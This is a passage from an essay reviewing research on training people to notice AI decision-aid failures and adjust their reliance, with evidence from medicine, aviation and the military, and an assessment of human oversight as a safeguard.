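That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but much harder for one with many. Suppose a trainer wants to show two examples each of eight kinds of failure. If she fits all 16 into 100 cases, trainees practise with an aid that is right only 84% of the time, and they may end up trusting it too little if it is right 99% of the time in real use. To keep failures as rare as they are in real use, she would need 1,600 cases. The sensible compromise is probably to include failures more often than they really occur, tell trainees so, and give them the true error rate. However,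 the warned students in Berlin show that people may not act on what they are told.

It isn't even clear what a language model's functions are. A doctor who has practised catching invented references may or may not look harder at a recommended dose. Updates can also introduce kinds of error that didn't exist when the trainer designed the course.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Error management training has people learn from their own errors, rather than from an aid's errors as in the Berlin experiments. The trainer gives learners basic information about, say, a new computer program, then sets difficult tasks without explaining how to do them, so they will almost certainly make errors. The trainer doesn't help with the errors but repeats encouraging slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

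Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The studies compared the method with step-by-step instruction that steers people away from errors, or with free exploration without the encouragement. On average, error management came out ahead by 0.44 standard deviations. The average hides a difference that matters here:

| Task used to judge the training | Average advantage, in standard deviations |
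|---|---|
| Similar to the training tasks | 0.20 |
| Different in structure, so that people had to work out a new solution | 0.80 |

An advantage of 0.80 standard deviations puts the average trainee at about the 79th percentile of people who learned another way, and an advantage of 0.20 puts the average trainee at about the 58th. Error management had no significant advantage during training, so a manager who judged courses by trainees' performance in class would see no reason to choose it.

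Keith and Frese think the method works partly because errors make people stop and consider what went wrong. In an earlier study, they found that learners also got better at controlling their frustration and at planning and checking their own work. All of this should help someone whose AI system has begun to behave oddly.

The changed tasks were closer to what people had practiced than the tasks general cognitive training is meant to improve, so the large figure for them is compatible with that training's poor record. For example, someone who has learned to format text by trial and error might then have to work out how to build a table in the same program. Only six of the 24 studies recruited employees instead of university students. Twenty-one taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used decision-making tasks, which are closer to a doctor's or a commander's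 work. In one of those three, by Gully and colleagues, people instructed to avoid errors did better by half a standard deviation.

Feedback probably matters too. Error management clearly helped in tasks where people could see the result of each action, such as a table appearing in a document, but had no reliable benefit where the results were hard to interpret. The difference between the two sets of studies fell just short of significance. If it is real, the method would work better in a simulator that shows trainees every error than on a ward where nobody learns the outcome for weeks. Keith and Frese didn't compare studies by the delay between training and testing, so their analysis doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

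People may be able to learn from errors without making them. Keith and Frese describe a study by Joung and colleagues in which two groups of firefighters read accounts of real incidents. One group's accounts included mistakes by the officer in charge, and the other's were success stories. The group that had read about mistakes then identified more of the problems in new scenarios. A hospital could try the same thing with records of cases in which someone followed its AI when it was wrong, since errors are far easier to collect than to recreate.

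### Preparing pilots for the unexpected

Commercial pilots have always trained for emergencies, and some programmes include a degree of surprise, according to *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018). But pilots usually know what is coming. For *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared just as they do in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in circumstances they hadn't practised.

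The pilots knew the faults but lacked practice in recognising them. Geven argues that routine drills leave out this step because everyone in the simulator already knows which emergency it is. Similarly, a doctor who has learned on a course that her AI misreads scans with metal implants might do well when the instructor announces an implant case but still miss the next one on a busy morning. The experiment had no group that trained differently, though, so it did not test whether other training would help.

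Dutch researchers compared predictable and unpredictable training for failures with 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten of the pilots knew in advance which failure to expect and repeated the same kind of run several times before moving on. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They practised different kinds of runs in mixed order, with changes in the wind and in the timing and side of the failure, and got an explanation after the first run of each pair.

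The pilots with the unpredictable runs took longer to identify failures during practice. In a surprise test later in the same session, they performed better and understood the situation better. The test combined the practised failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power, then the rudder lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to work out how to land, which they hadn't practised. As with error management training, the harder form of practice made performance look worse at first but improved it later.

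The same pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to the practice, in which the airspeed display slowly began to read too low. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they handled it. With only ten pilots in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits the pattern from Berlin. Varied practice helped people handle new versions and combinations of the failures they had trained on, but there is no sign that it helped them handle surprise in general.

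Other training prepares people for the surprise itself. Pilots call the immediate jolt of an unexpected event startle, and it can disrupt thinking just when someone has to work out what is wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of startle training by Gillen, who argues that such training should concentrate on the first 30 seconds. The flight 447 accident suggests why, since the pilot flying began to pull the nose up within seconds. Gillen also called for research on whether the benefits last over longer intervals.

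Mohrmann and Field (2017), in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, tested a procedure for responding to an unexpected problem and then working out its cause. Crews first steady the aircraft, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan to gain time. Then they form an idea of what is wrong, act on it, plan for what else could happen, and repeat these steps as they learn more. In many existing procedures, crews diagnose the fault once and proceed from there, which works only if the fault is clear.

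Fourteen two-pilot crews faced a situation designed to be unclear. One engine's oil grew hot. After a lightning strike, the pilots could manually set the other engine only to idle or nearly full power. The automatic thrust control still worked in one mode but switched off if they chose certain other modes. Thunderstorms were approaching the airport they had left. They had fuel for several hours, so it made sense to take their time.

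Seven crews had learned the procedure from reading material, a class and a reference card. Four had the same training plus a new display of risks, and three had neither. Training alone didn't lead crews to follow the procedure more closely, and on some measures they followed it less. Adding the display did lead crews to plan more for things that might go wrong. Across all 14 crews, those who managed their time well before tackling the problem, and spent longer on what was uncertain, tended to perform better, but these links were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

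There were too few crews to establish whether the procedure works. The result looks like another case of people under pressure not doing what they were told. The obvious next step is to have crews rehearse the procedure in several different confusing situations before the test. Putting a prompt on the screen may also be easier than expecting a crew to remember a class.

### Practice with AI teammates

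*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes training for work with AI-controlled drones that will fly beside fighter jets and propose targets. Forty military aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds they saw a picture and a statement, supposedly from a drone, about a target's position relative to a reference point. They had ten seconds to say whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong.

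After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew practised on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes, judging 160 statements and seeing the answer after each. The other 22 had no practice. Everyone flew again a day later. The trained group's error rate fell from 48% to 25%, while the untrained group's fell from 51% to 43%. Trained aircrew also answered faster, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 7.1.

Half of the statements were wrong, so guessing would produce errors about 50% of the time, and neither group did better than that before the training. In those 45 minutes, people probably learned the spatial judgement itself. This is useful because nobody can check a drone's proposal without it, and the training halved the errors. But the test used the same task and the same kind of error as the training, and a drone that is wrong half the time gives nobody a reason to become complacent. We can't tell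 from this whether trained aircrew would catch one wrong target after 200 correct ones.

Training can also address the opposite problem, that people neglect an aid that would help them. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), people judged the movements of ships with a machine-learning aid. At first the researchers required them to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often, so that they would experience how well this worked. Once people could choose, they did both less than the training had required. They still did better than in trials without the aid, though some of that improvement may have come from the aid's help rather than the training.

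The habit therefore carried over only partly, even though the task and the aid stayed the same. Strengthening it would be unsafe without also training people to recognise failures. Someone who has learned from experience that using the aid often brings good results is like the Berlin students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis.

Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, propose training better suited to an AI that changes. Their simulator sessions would include ambiguous AI behaviour with no clear right or wrong response. Instructors would assess whether pilots notice that they are confused, tell each other, and act before the situation gets worse. This addresses a weakness of planted failures, since in practice people seldom know whether they are looking at a failure. However, the proposal has not been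 trialled, and it would give trainees less of the clear feedback that seemed to help in error management training.

A direct test of training for a changing AI would combine several of these designs. Some trainees would encounter many different failures, mixed unpredictably with correct advice, while others would practise for just as long with an AI that made no mistakes. Months later, the researchers would change the AI so that its errors occurred in cases neither group had practised. They would leave the AI unchanged for some people in each group to detect overreaction.

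### Planting test cases in real work

What people learn from failures might last longer if they kept encountering failures on the job. Airport security software already provides this kind of practice by occasionally adding the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the weapon was a test. Screeners therefore see far more weapons than passengers carry, and they find out immediately whether they missed a test weapon.

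These images test whether a screener can find a weapon. To test how someone relies on an aid, an employer has to plant errors in the aid's output. A hospital could take old scans with known tumours, remove the program's marks from some of them, and mix them into a radiologist's daily list. After she read each test scan, the system would tell her that it was a test and whether she had found the tumour. The hospital could also add false marks to healthy scans to test for commission errors.

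Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and one in 200 contains a planted error. She would see one every four working days, or about 55 a year, and they would take up half a percent of her reading time. That is enough to estimate how often she catches such errors to within about 13 percentage points either way, which is much more precise than the dermatology data allow with five wrong recommendations per person. The hospital would also see whether she was checking less as the months passed, which a single test can't show.

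Planted errors should also counter the decline in attention described earlier, because regular tests give people a reason to expect errors. But if the hospital reuses its old scans too often, radiologists will recognise them. Someone who finds a glaring error may also take it for a test and not report it, so staff need a rule to treat every error as real until the system identifies it as a test. Tests also can't show whether the AI has become less accurate, because the hospital decides how many errors they contain. The hospital still has to follow up real cases to check the AI's accuracy.

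The method doesn't suit every job. A hospital can't add fictional patients to a ward, and withholding a real sepsis alert to see whether a nurse notices would be indefensible. Tests for this kind of work have to use a simulator or old records, where the nurse knows she isn't treating anyone.

Tests in live work also have the limitation seen in Berlin. A radiologist who regularly sees scans with missing marks will probably become good at finding unmarked tumours, but may be no better at noticing that the program has started to mix up left and right. The hospital can only plant errors that somebody already knows about, so it should add new kinds as soon as staff or the supplier discover them, especially after an update.

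## Teaching people about AI and about their own reasoning

Practice with planted failures prepares people for the kinds of failure they practised. Instruction could cover more kinds, because a teacher can describe errors that there isn't time to stage. A course might explain how AI systems work and go wrong, show people how good their own judgement is, or teach them a method for questioning a conclusion. But instruction may have only a limited effect, since most of the students in Berlin who got only a warning still overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

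### AI courses for doctors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

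Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. Their top-ranked diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group given flawed advice still got good advice on half of its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, physicians who got a wrong recommendation put the right diagnosis first only about 62% of the time. Wrong advice could only affect the physicians who looked at it, and NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. On that figure, those physicians were about 41 percentage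 points less likely to get the diagnosis right when the recommendation was wrong.

The trial shows that physicians were still quite vulnerable after 20 hours of instruction, some of it on exactly this problem. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to give both kinds of advice to trained and untrained physicians and compare the losses. With 22 people in each of the four groups, that comparison would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a course that cut the loss from 20 points to 14 could easily appear to have no effect.

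The trial also had no group without AI. A wrong recommendation can lead a physician away from a diagnosis she would have made alone, but she also loses the help that a correct one would have given, and the 14-point difference combines the two effects. An earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that the lost help could account for a large part of the difference. Among 58 physicians who had taken AI training, those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

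In that earlier trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Trained physicians therefore failed to use some of its good advice, while those in the later trial accepted some bad advice. A course that only makes people warier would lead them to accept less bad advice but also to reject more good advice. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 70% of the time and her AI 90% of the time, with only the AI right in 27 of 100 cases and only the doctor right in 7. If she has been following the AI whenever they disagree, and a course leads her to reject a fifth of those answers at random, she gains 1.4 right decisions and loses 5.4 per 100 cases.

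Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any inaccurate information has a similar effect. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis might mislead doctors just as much, so the trial doesn't establish that they deferred to ChatGPT because it was an AI. To test that, some physicians would have to get the same wrong suggestions from a human colleague. If doctors are equally likely to believe a wrong statement from any source, a course should give them practice in weighing medical evidence more than facts about language models. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give some reason to think that the source does matter, since people who at first disagreed with an AI gave way much more often than people who disagreed with a human advisor. But those experiments used general questions, and the people answering them had no professional knowledge to rely on.

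Medical schools have begun to teach the subject before students reach the wards. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard an introductory lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked on a diagnostic case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. The students who had been weakest beforehand gained most, partly because they had the most room to improve.

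Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers got better both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They seem to have known that the chatbot had influenced their answers but not whether it had improved them. A student who recognised a change as a mistake at the time would not have made it. Asking doctors how much an AI influenced them therefore won't reveal whether it misled them. As in the Pakistan study, everyone received the same instruction, so the exercise doesn't show what the lecture contributed. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such a case with a teacher-led discussion, where the 26 students would at least learn that they had been right to begin with.

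The reminder can instead appear on the screen while the doctor works, as in the later trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

Since a doctor has to compare the AI's accuracy with her own, it seems reasonable to teach people to judge their own accuracy. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tried this with 249 people recruited online. Participants answered difficult four-option logic questions, saw an AI's advice and answered again. They completed two sets of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each set. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right.

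Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. About half of the participants got these questions as a tutorial, which showed them the correct answer and, if they had answered incorrectly, explained why they were wrong. Among the 87 tutored people whose first estimate of their score had been inaccurate, the average error fell from 1.67 questions out of six before the tutorial to 1.14 afterwards.

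Some of that improvement was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers picked people who had just made a bad estimate. They did not compare them with people who had misjudged themselves equally badly but had not taken the tutorial, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the tutorial.

The same problem affects a more alarming result. Among people who had underestimated their score, accuracy fell from 73% before the tutorial to 55% after it. He and colleagues suggest that these people became overconfident, or lost faith in the AI when they saw it make mistakes. But chance could also explain the drop, because someone who scores unusually well, partly by luck, is likely to underestimate the score and to do worse on the next set. Consistent with this, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated their score, and both groups ended up closer to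 the overall average of 57%. Accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly between everyone who had the tutorial and everyone who didn't.

Liu, whose Resilience Stress Test uses the same data, compared participants with and without the tutorial on only the questions where the AI was wrong. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower with the tutorial, with a margin of error from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 6.0. A small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

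Better self-knowledge can fail to improve decisions because it often doesn't change them. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 85% of the time. She knows how accurate her AI is, and when they disagree, she always follows whichever she believes is more accurate. Then a course teaches her that she is right only 70% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Before the course | Right decisions | After the course | Right decisions |
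|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Keeps her own answer | 70% | Keeps her own answer | 70% |
| 80% | Keeps her own answer | 70% | Follows the AI | 80% |
| 90% | Follows the AI | 90% | Follows the AI | 90% |

The course helps her only if the AI's accuracy lies between her actual accuracy and what she used to believe it was. Even then, it makes her worse at resisting wrong advice. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, she used to keep her own answers, so she was right on 70% of the questions it got wrong. Now she follows the AI and gets all of those questions wrong, although she makes more right decisions overall. A measure like Liu's would record this sensible change as a severe decline.

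To resist wrong advice and still benefit from good advice, she needs to know which of her answers are weak. She might average 70% because she is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If she can tell them apart, she can keep her own answers on the easy cases and follow the AI, which is right 80% of the time, on the hard ones. She would then be right 85% of the time. Learning her average score doesn't help her tell the cases apart. A tutorial that told people which kinds of question they tend to get wrong might help, but four questions are too few to identify those kinds.

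### Learning to question a conclusion

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a course that teaches a way of thinking to naval officers who have to decide whether an unidentified aircraft means to attack their ship. They based the course on interviews with officers who had faced this decision, and on the differences between experienced and less experienced ones.

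An officer who suspects an attack turns the suspicion into a story by working out what must already have happened if he is right, what should be happening now and what should come next. Then he looks for gaps in the story and for evidence that conflicts with it, and tries to explain them. If the explanations become far-fetched, he builds and tests a different story. In the meantime, he plans for the possibility that he is wrong.

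In one real incident, an aircraft appeared on radar near an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, headed towards it, didn't answer the radio and then began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack, but an attacker had no reason to circle in plain view, and the best explanation he could find was that the attacker's radar had broken. The captain had readied the ship's weapons in case it was an attack, but he thought the aircraft might be a friendly one with a broken radio, trying to fly the triangular course that identifies returning planes and doing it badly. His explanation also needed some assumptions, but they were easier to believe, and he was right.

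Officers also practise by imagining that a crystal ball that is never wrong has shown their conclusion to be false, even though everything they observed is true. They have to explain how that could be, then assume that their explanation is wrong too and find another. A doctor could do the same with an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia. The doctor would assume that the fever and the shadow on the X-ray are real but that the patient doesn't have pneumonia, and look for another explanation, such as a blood clot in the lung, that can be tested for.

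Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice, using simulated scenarios that they paused three times to question the officers. In one study, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed challenges in their jobs. Afterwards, the trained officers listed 1.4 pieces of evidence against a given assessment at each pause, compared with 0.9 for the others. They were also about twice as likely to have a contingency plan, though only 13% had one. The other study had no comparison group. Its 35 officers had about four hours of training, and the evidence they listed rose from 1.6 to 2.6 pieces.

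The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. Each study used two scenarios, and training improved accuracy in only one. In that scenario, 77% of trained officers agreed with him in the first study, compared with 43% of the others. In the second study, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, but the rise was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses.

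The researchers also asked officers directly for conflicting evidence and alternative explanations, so that untrained officers would know what was wanted. This makes the comparison fairer, but the studies therefore measured how well people question a conclusion when asked to, and a doctor isn't asked to each time her AI makes a recommendation.

Officers can't question everything, so the course teaches them to think further only when there is time, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or something about it doesn't quite fit. That is sound advice for judging an ambiguous aircraft, but an AI's confident errors often look routine, so the doctor may see no reason to think further. She might do better to apply the method to a few recommendations chosen at random, or to every recommendation above a certain level of risk.

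Such training apparently doesn't make people hesitant. Officers' confidence in their assessments did not fall in either naval study, and *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues) reports the same from an experiment with the US Army. The naval chapter also mentions, without giving results, a version that teaches helicopter pilots to monitor the reliability of a decision aid and to check it more or less closely depending on the stakes and the time available.

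### Comparing one's reasons with an expert's

Courses like this need a good instructor, and experts are scarce. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a way for trainees to learn from experts' judgement without the experts being there. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes the method. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several points. At each one they rank a few options, such as what to do first or which signs to watch, and write down their reasons. Then they see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts saw that they had missed.

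Klein and Borders tried the method on Marines, using scenarios about dealing with civilians in a foreign country. Over about three hours, 29 Marines worked through four scenarios with the experts' answers and 31 worked through them without. Both groups started at the same level. By the last scenario, those who had seen the experts' answers made the same first choice as the experts 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Thirty young army officers, who used a tablet and took less than an hour, improved from 48% to 58%, but they had no comparison group.

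The panel began with eight experts, but the researchers removed five because their answers didn't fit the approach the course was meant to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. The score therefore measures how far trainees came to think like the remaining three. Thinking like them may well be worth teaching, but a higher score doesn't show that trainees make better decisions. Klein and Borders, who both worked for companies connected with the method, acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the panel relates to performance on the job.

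A hospital could easily write scenarios in which an AI makes a recommendation and trainees rank what to check before accepting it. Finding a good panel of experts would be harder. Senior doctors can explain why a patient's symptoms don't fit a diagnosis, and that knowledge lasts. But if the supplier replaced the model last month, the doctors may know no more than the trainees about where it goes wrong, and trainees who read the doctors' reasons may learn to look for errors that the new version no longer makes.

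### Prompts to plan and reflect

Neither of these courses was tested on a task that changed without warning. In *Adaptability from a Process Perspective*, Jundt (2009) ran such a test with 283 students and much more general instruction. The students defended an area on a simulated radar screen by working out what each target was and whether to shoot it down. After six practice rounds, the task changed. Some students faced 18 targets instead of 12. Others had to identify targets from new readings because the old ones no longer worked, or learn that certain targets now needed attention first.

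Jundt told about half of the students that it helps to make plans, monitor one's understanding and evaluate one's strategies, and asked them between rounds whether they were doing so. This had no significant effect on their scores after the change, and showed no sign of working better for one kind of change than another. Studies that Stasielowicz cites found that people who plan and monitor their progress adapt better, but such people may differ from others in many ways. Jundt's experiment suggests that reminding people to plan and monitor isn't enough to make them adapt better.

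Among students who faced new readings, those who noticed the change learned more about the readings, those who learned more used them more accurately, and those who used them more accurately scored higher. A reminder to reflect may help someone notice a change, but it doesn't tell them what the new readings mean. The reminders may also have added little because all the students had a manual with the new information and two minutes to study their results after each round, neither of which a nurse usually has when software changes.

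The naval course may have worked better because it was more specific. It taught officers what an attack involves, such as a motive, a suitable target and a way of finding it, so they knew what a gap in the story would look like. Cohen and colleagues argue that their method makes little sense apart from a particular field, which fits the poor record of general thinking courses. But they measured answers to direct questions, and their course might have looked less effective if they had measured performance on a task, as Jundt did.

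### Teaching where a particular model fails

A doctor who knows that AI can be wrong, and knows how to question a diagnosis, still has to decide which diagnoses to question. Learning that the model she uses is unreliable for children, for example, would help her more than general advice. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to produce such specific lessons automatically. Their program maps cases so that similar ones lie close together, then searches the map for areas where people should have relied on the AI differently. A language model describes each area and refines the description by comparing cases inside the area with cases outside it. Users learn rules based on these descriptions before they start work.

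This method can make people and AI more accurate together, according to experiments in which people identified objects in pictures or answered questions. It is better than a list of the model's errors in one way, because it starts from what people did. If radiologists already catch the program's mistakes on patients with metal implants, they don't need a lesson about implants.

Other experiments also support teaching specific lessons. In one by Chiang and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, a brief session explained that a model may perform worse on some kinds of data than others. People then relied on the model less when the data differed from its training data. In another of Chiang's experiments, a more general lesson about machine learning reduced over-reliance only among people who were good at the task. The others may have had no better answer than the model's.

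The more specific a lesson is, the sooner an update can make it wrong. In the earlier example, the AI did poorly with children until an update fixed this. The doctor's rule of deciding for herself about children raised her overall accuracy by 2.4 points before the update and lowered it by 5.6 points after. If she knows only that the AI has been updated, she should keep the rule only if the chance that the weakness remains is more than 5.6 / (2.4 + 5.6), or 70%. Suppose each update has a 20% chance of fixing the weakness. She should then keep the rule after one update but drop it after two, because the chance that the weakness remains has fallen to 64%. These figures depend on how accurate the updated AI would be with children. If an update raised that accuracy only to 75%, an outdated rule would lower her overall accuracy by just 1 point, and she could reasonably keep it much longer.

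If the hospital tests the new version, she doesn't have to guess. By the formula used earlier for detecting a decline, about ten children's cases with known diagnoses are enough on average to show, with odds of 100 to 1, that the AI's accuracy has risen from 58% to 98%. If its accuracy is still 58%, about five are enough to show that. So few are needed because the difference is large and the hospital knows which kind of case to test. The hospital can then recheck every rule it teaches each time the supplier changes the model, and withdraw the ones that no longer hold.

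Staff also need to be told when a rule no longer applies, because a doctor who decides for herself with every child will see no sign that she could stop. Stasielowicz's bank experiment suggests that the message should name the cases that have changed.

To find new weaknesses, which rechecking old rules won't reveal, the hospital has to run the new version on a wide range of past cases and look for groups in which it does badly. A method like that of Mozannar and colleagues could do part of this work within a day of an update, since it can compare the model's new answers with diagnoses the hospital already has. But the method also needs data on how people rely on the model, and so soon after an update, the only data available are from the old version.

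## Can adaptable people serve as a safeguard?

Hospitals, armies and governments often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for this. The people who write such rules seldom spell out why they expect the person to help. If the answer is that people can adapt when the AI goes wrong, the argument has four premises:

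1. AI systems in use will sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee.
2. The person in charge has the information and time to detect such a failure.
3. Employers can select or train people who notice failures and revise their reliance reliably enough.
4. This ability lasts as failures become rarer and the AI becomes better at the task than the person.

If all four are true, an adaptable person is an effective safeguard. Every one is necessary, since even a very well-trained doctor can't catch an error that doesn't show up in anything she sees.

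### Failures nobody foresaw

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Epic's developers couldn't have tested their sepsis model on patients from a pandemic that hadn't happened yet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives a more general reason, based on AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody has spelled out in advance, so they can't list everything an agent might do, let alone test it.

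Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better alignment, meaning making AI do what people intend, will remove the need for oversight. They say this view relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that different users want conflicting things from the same system. Better alignment also wouldn't have helped much at Michigan, where the model worked as its makers had intended but the patients changed.

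But this premise supports only having some safeguard, which might be a second program or an automatic shutdown instead of a person. The premise also covers only failures that nobody foresaw. Green argues that if officials already know an algorithm is too inaccurate to use alone, they should improve it or stop using it, because people can't be relied on to correct its errors.

### Information and time

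People do catch unforeseen errors in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A program shows them a risk score calculated from county records. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, workers drew on their experience and outside information to send cases for investigation even when the displayed score was low. They could also look up the correct records.

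Many of the scores were only mildly wrong, so the fault was not a severe test. The workers also didn't need to realise that the program was faulty, because they could reject a score that didn't fit the family they were assessing. Still, this is good evidence for the second premise in jobs like theirs, where people have a source of information that the fault hasn't corrupted and enough time to consult it.

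Other jobs offer much less. A doctor who seldom learns the outcome of a case may need years to detect a modest decline in her AI's accuracy, as the earlier calculation showed. Someone who supervises an agent has the opposite problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe plans, reasoning and actions appearing faster than anyone can review them. Users who have to approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes automatic tests.

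An AI system can also narrow what people look at. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide difficult questions into smaller ones and refer those it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions that required finding several separate facts, but not with judging whether an AI assistant in a recorded conversation was behaving suspiciously. The smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, rather than the assistant's behavior.

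The second premise depends on whether the job gives people evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and time to use it, so an employer can't make the premise true by choosing better people.

### Noticing and revising reliably enough

Twenty of Green's 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having a clerk approve every decision. Another 14 stress that people must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

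Green argues that people are bad at judging when to accept an algorithm's output. London police officers who checked the matches proposed by a facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

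The London case is clear evidence of misplaced reliance. The judges' decisions are harder to interpret. A judge who detains someone despite a low score may understand the algorithm well but be less willing to take a risk. Such caution can't excuse treating people with the same score differently by race, but that is a different failing from not noticing that an algorithm is wrong.

In a more recent controlled test, Xu and colleagues gave 46 people recruited online hard questions, along with the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated most likely and a short explanation of each. The researchers had picked questions on which the model's confidence was lowest, because a human check should be most useful there. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

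The 61% doesn't mean that the AI talked people out of correct answers. On the questions the model got wrong, people working without help were right only 19% of the time, and people who saw its suggestions were right 25% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion still got only 29% right. The questions were too hard for them. Specialists might do much better, but Xu and colleagues didn't test any. Still, an error gets past the safeguard whether the overseer was misled or never knew the answer.

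The best reply to this pessimism is that most of these people had little preparation for the job, and organisations can prepare people better. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and can fire without a human command, although an operator can stop either system from firing. Crews can also use slower modes that leave identification or firing to people.

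The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic operation the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics described the Army's training as rote drills that left little room for judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required human confirmation, and a person confirmed the attack.

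The Navy relied more on people. Several trained sailors help identify a contact, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may not be working properly. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown that the aircraft was civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

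Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can reduce automation bias but can't rule out accidents, especially under stress. The comparison is weaker evidence for the first claim than it may seem. It gives no accident rates, the two systems face different threats, and the Navy manual, which dates from three years after the airliner was shot down, doesn't show how the Vincennes crew had learned to treat the system. The cases do suggest that doctrine and training influence whether people trust a system too much or too little. The Patriot crews believed a system that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew went against one that was right. Training crews to be suspicious may reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

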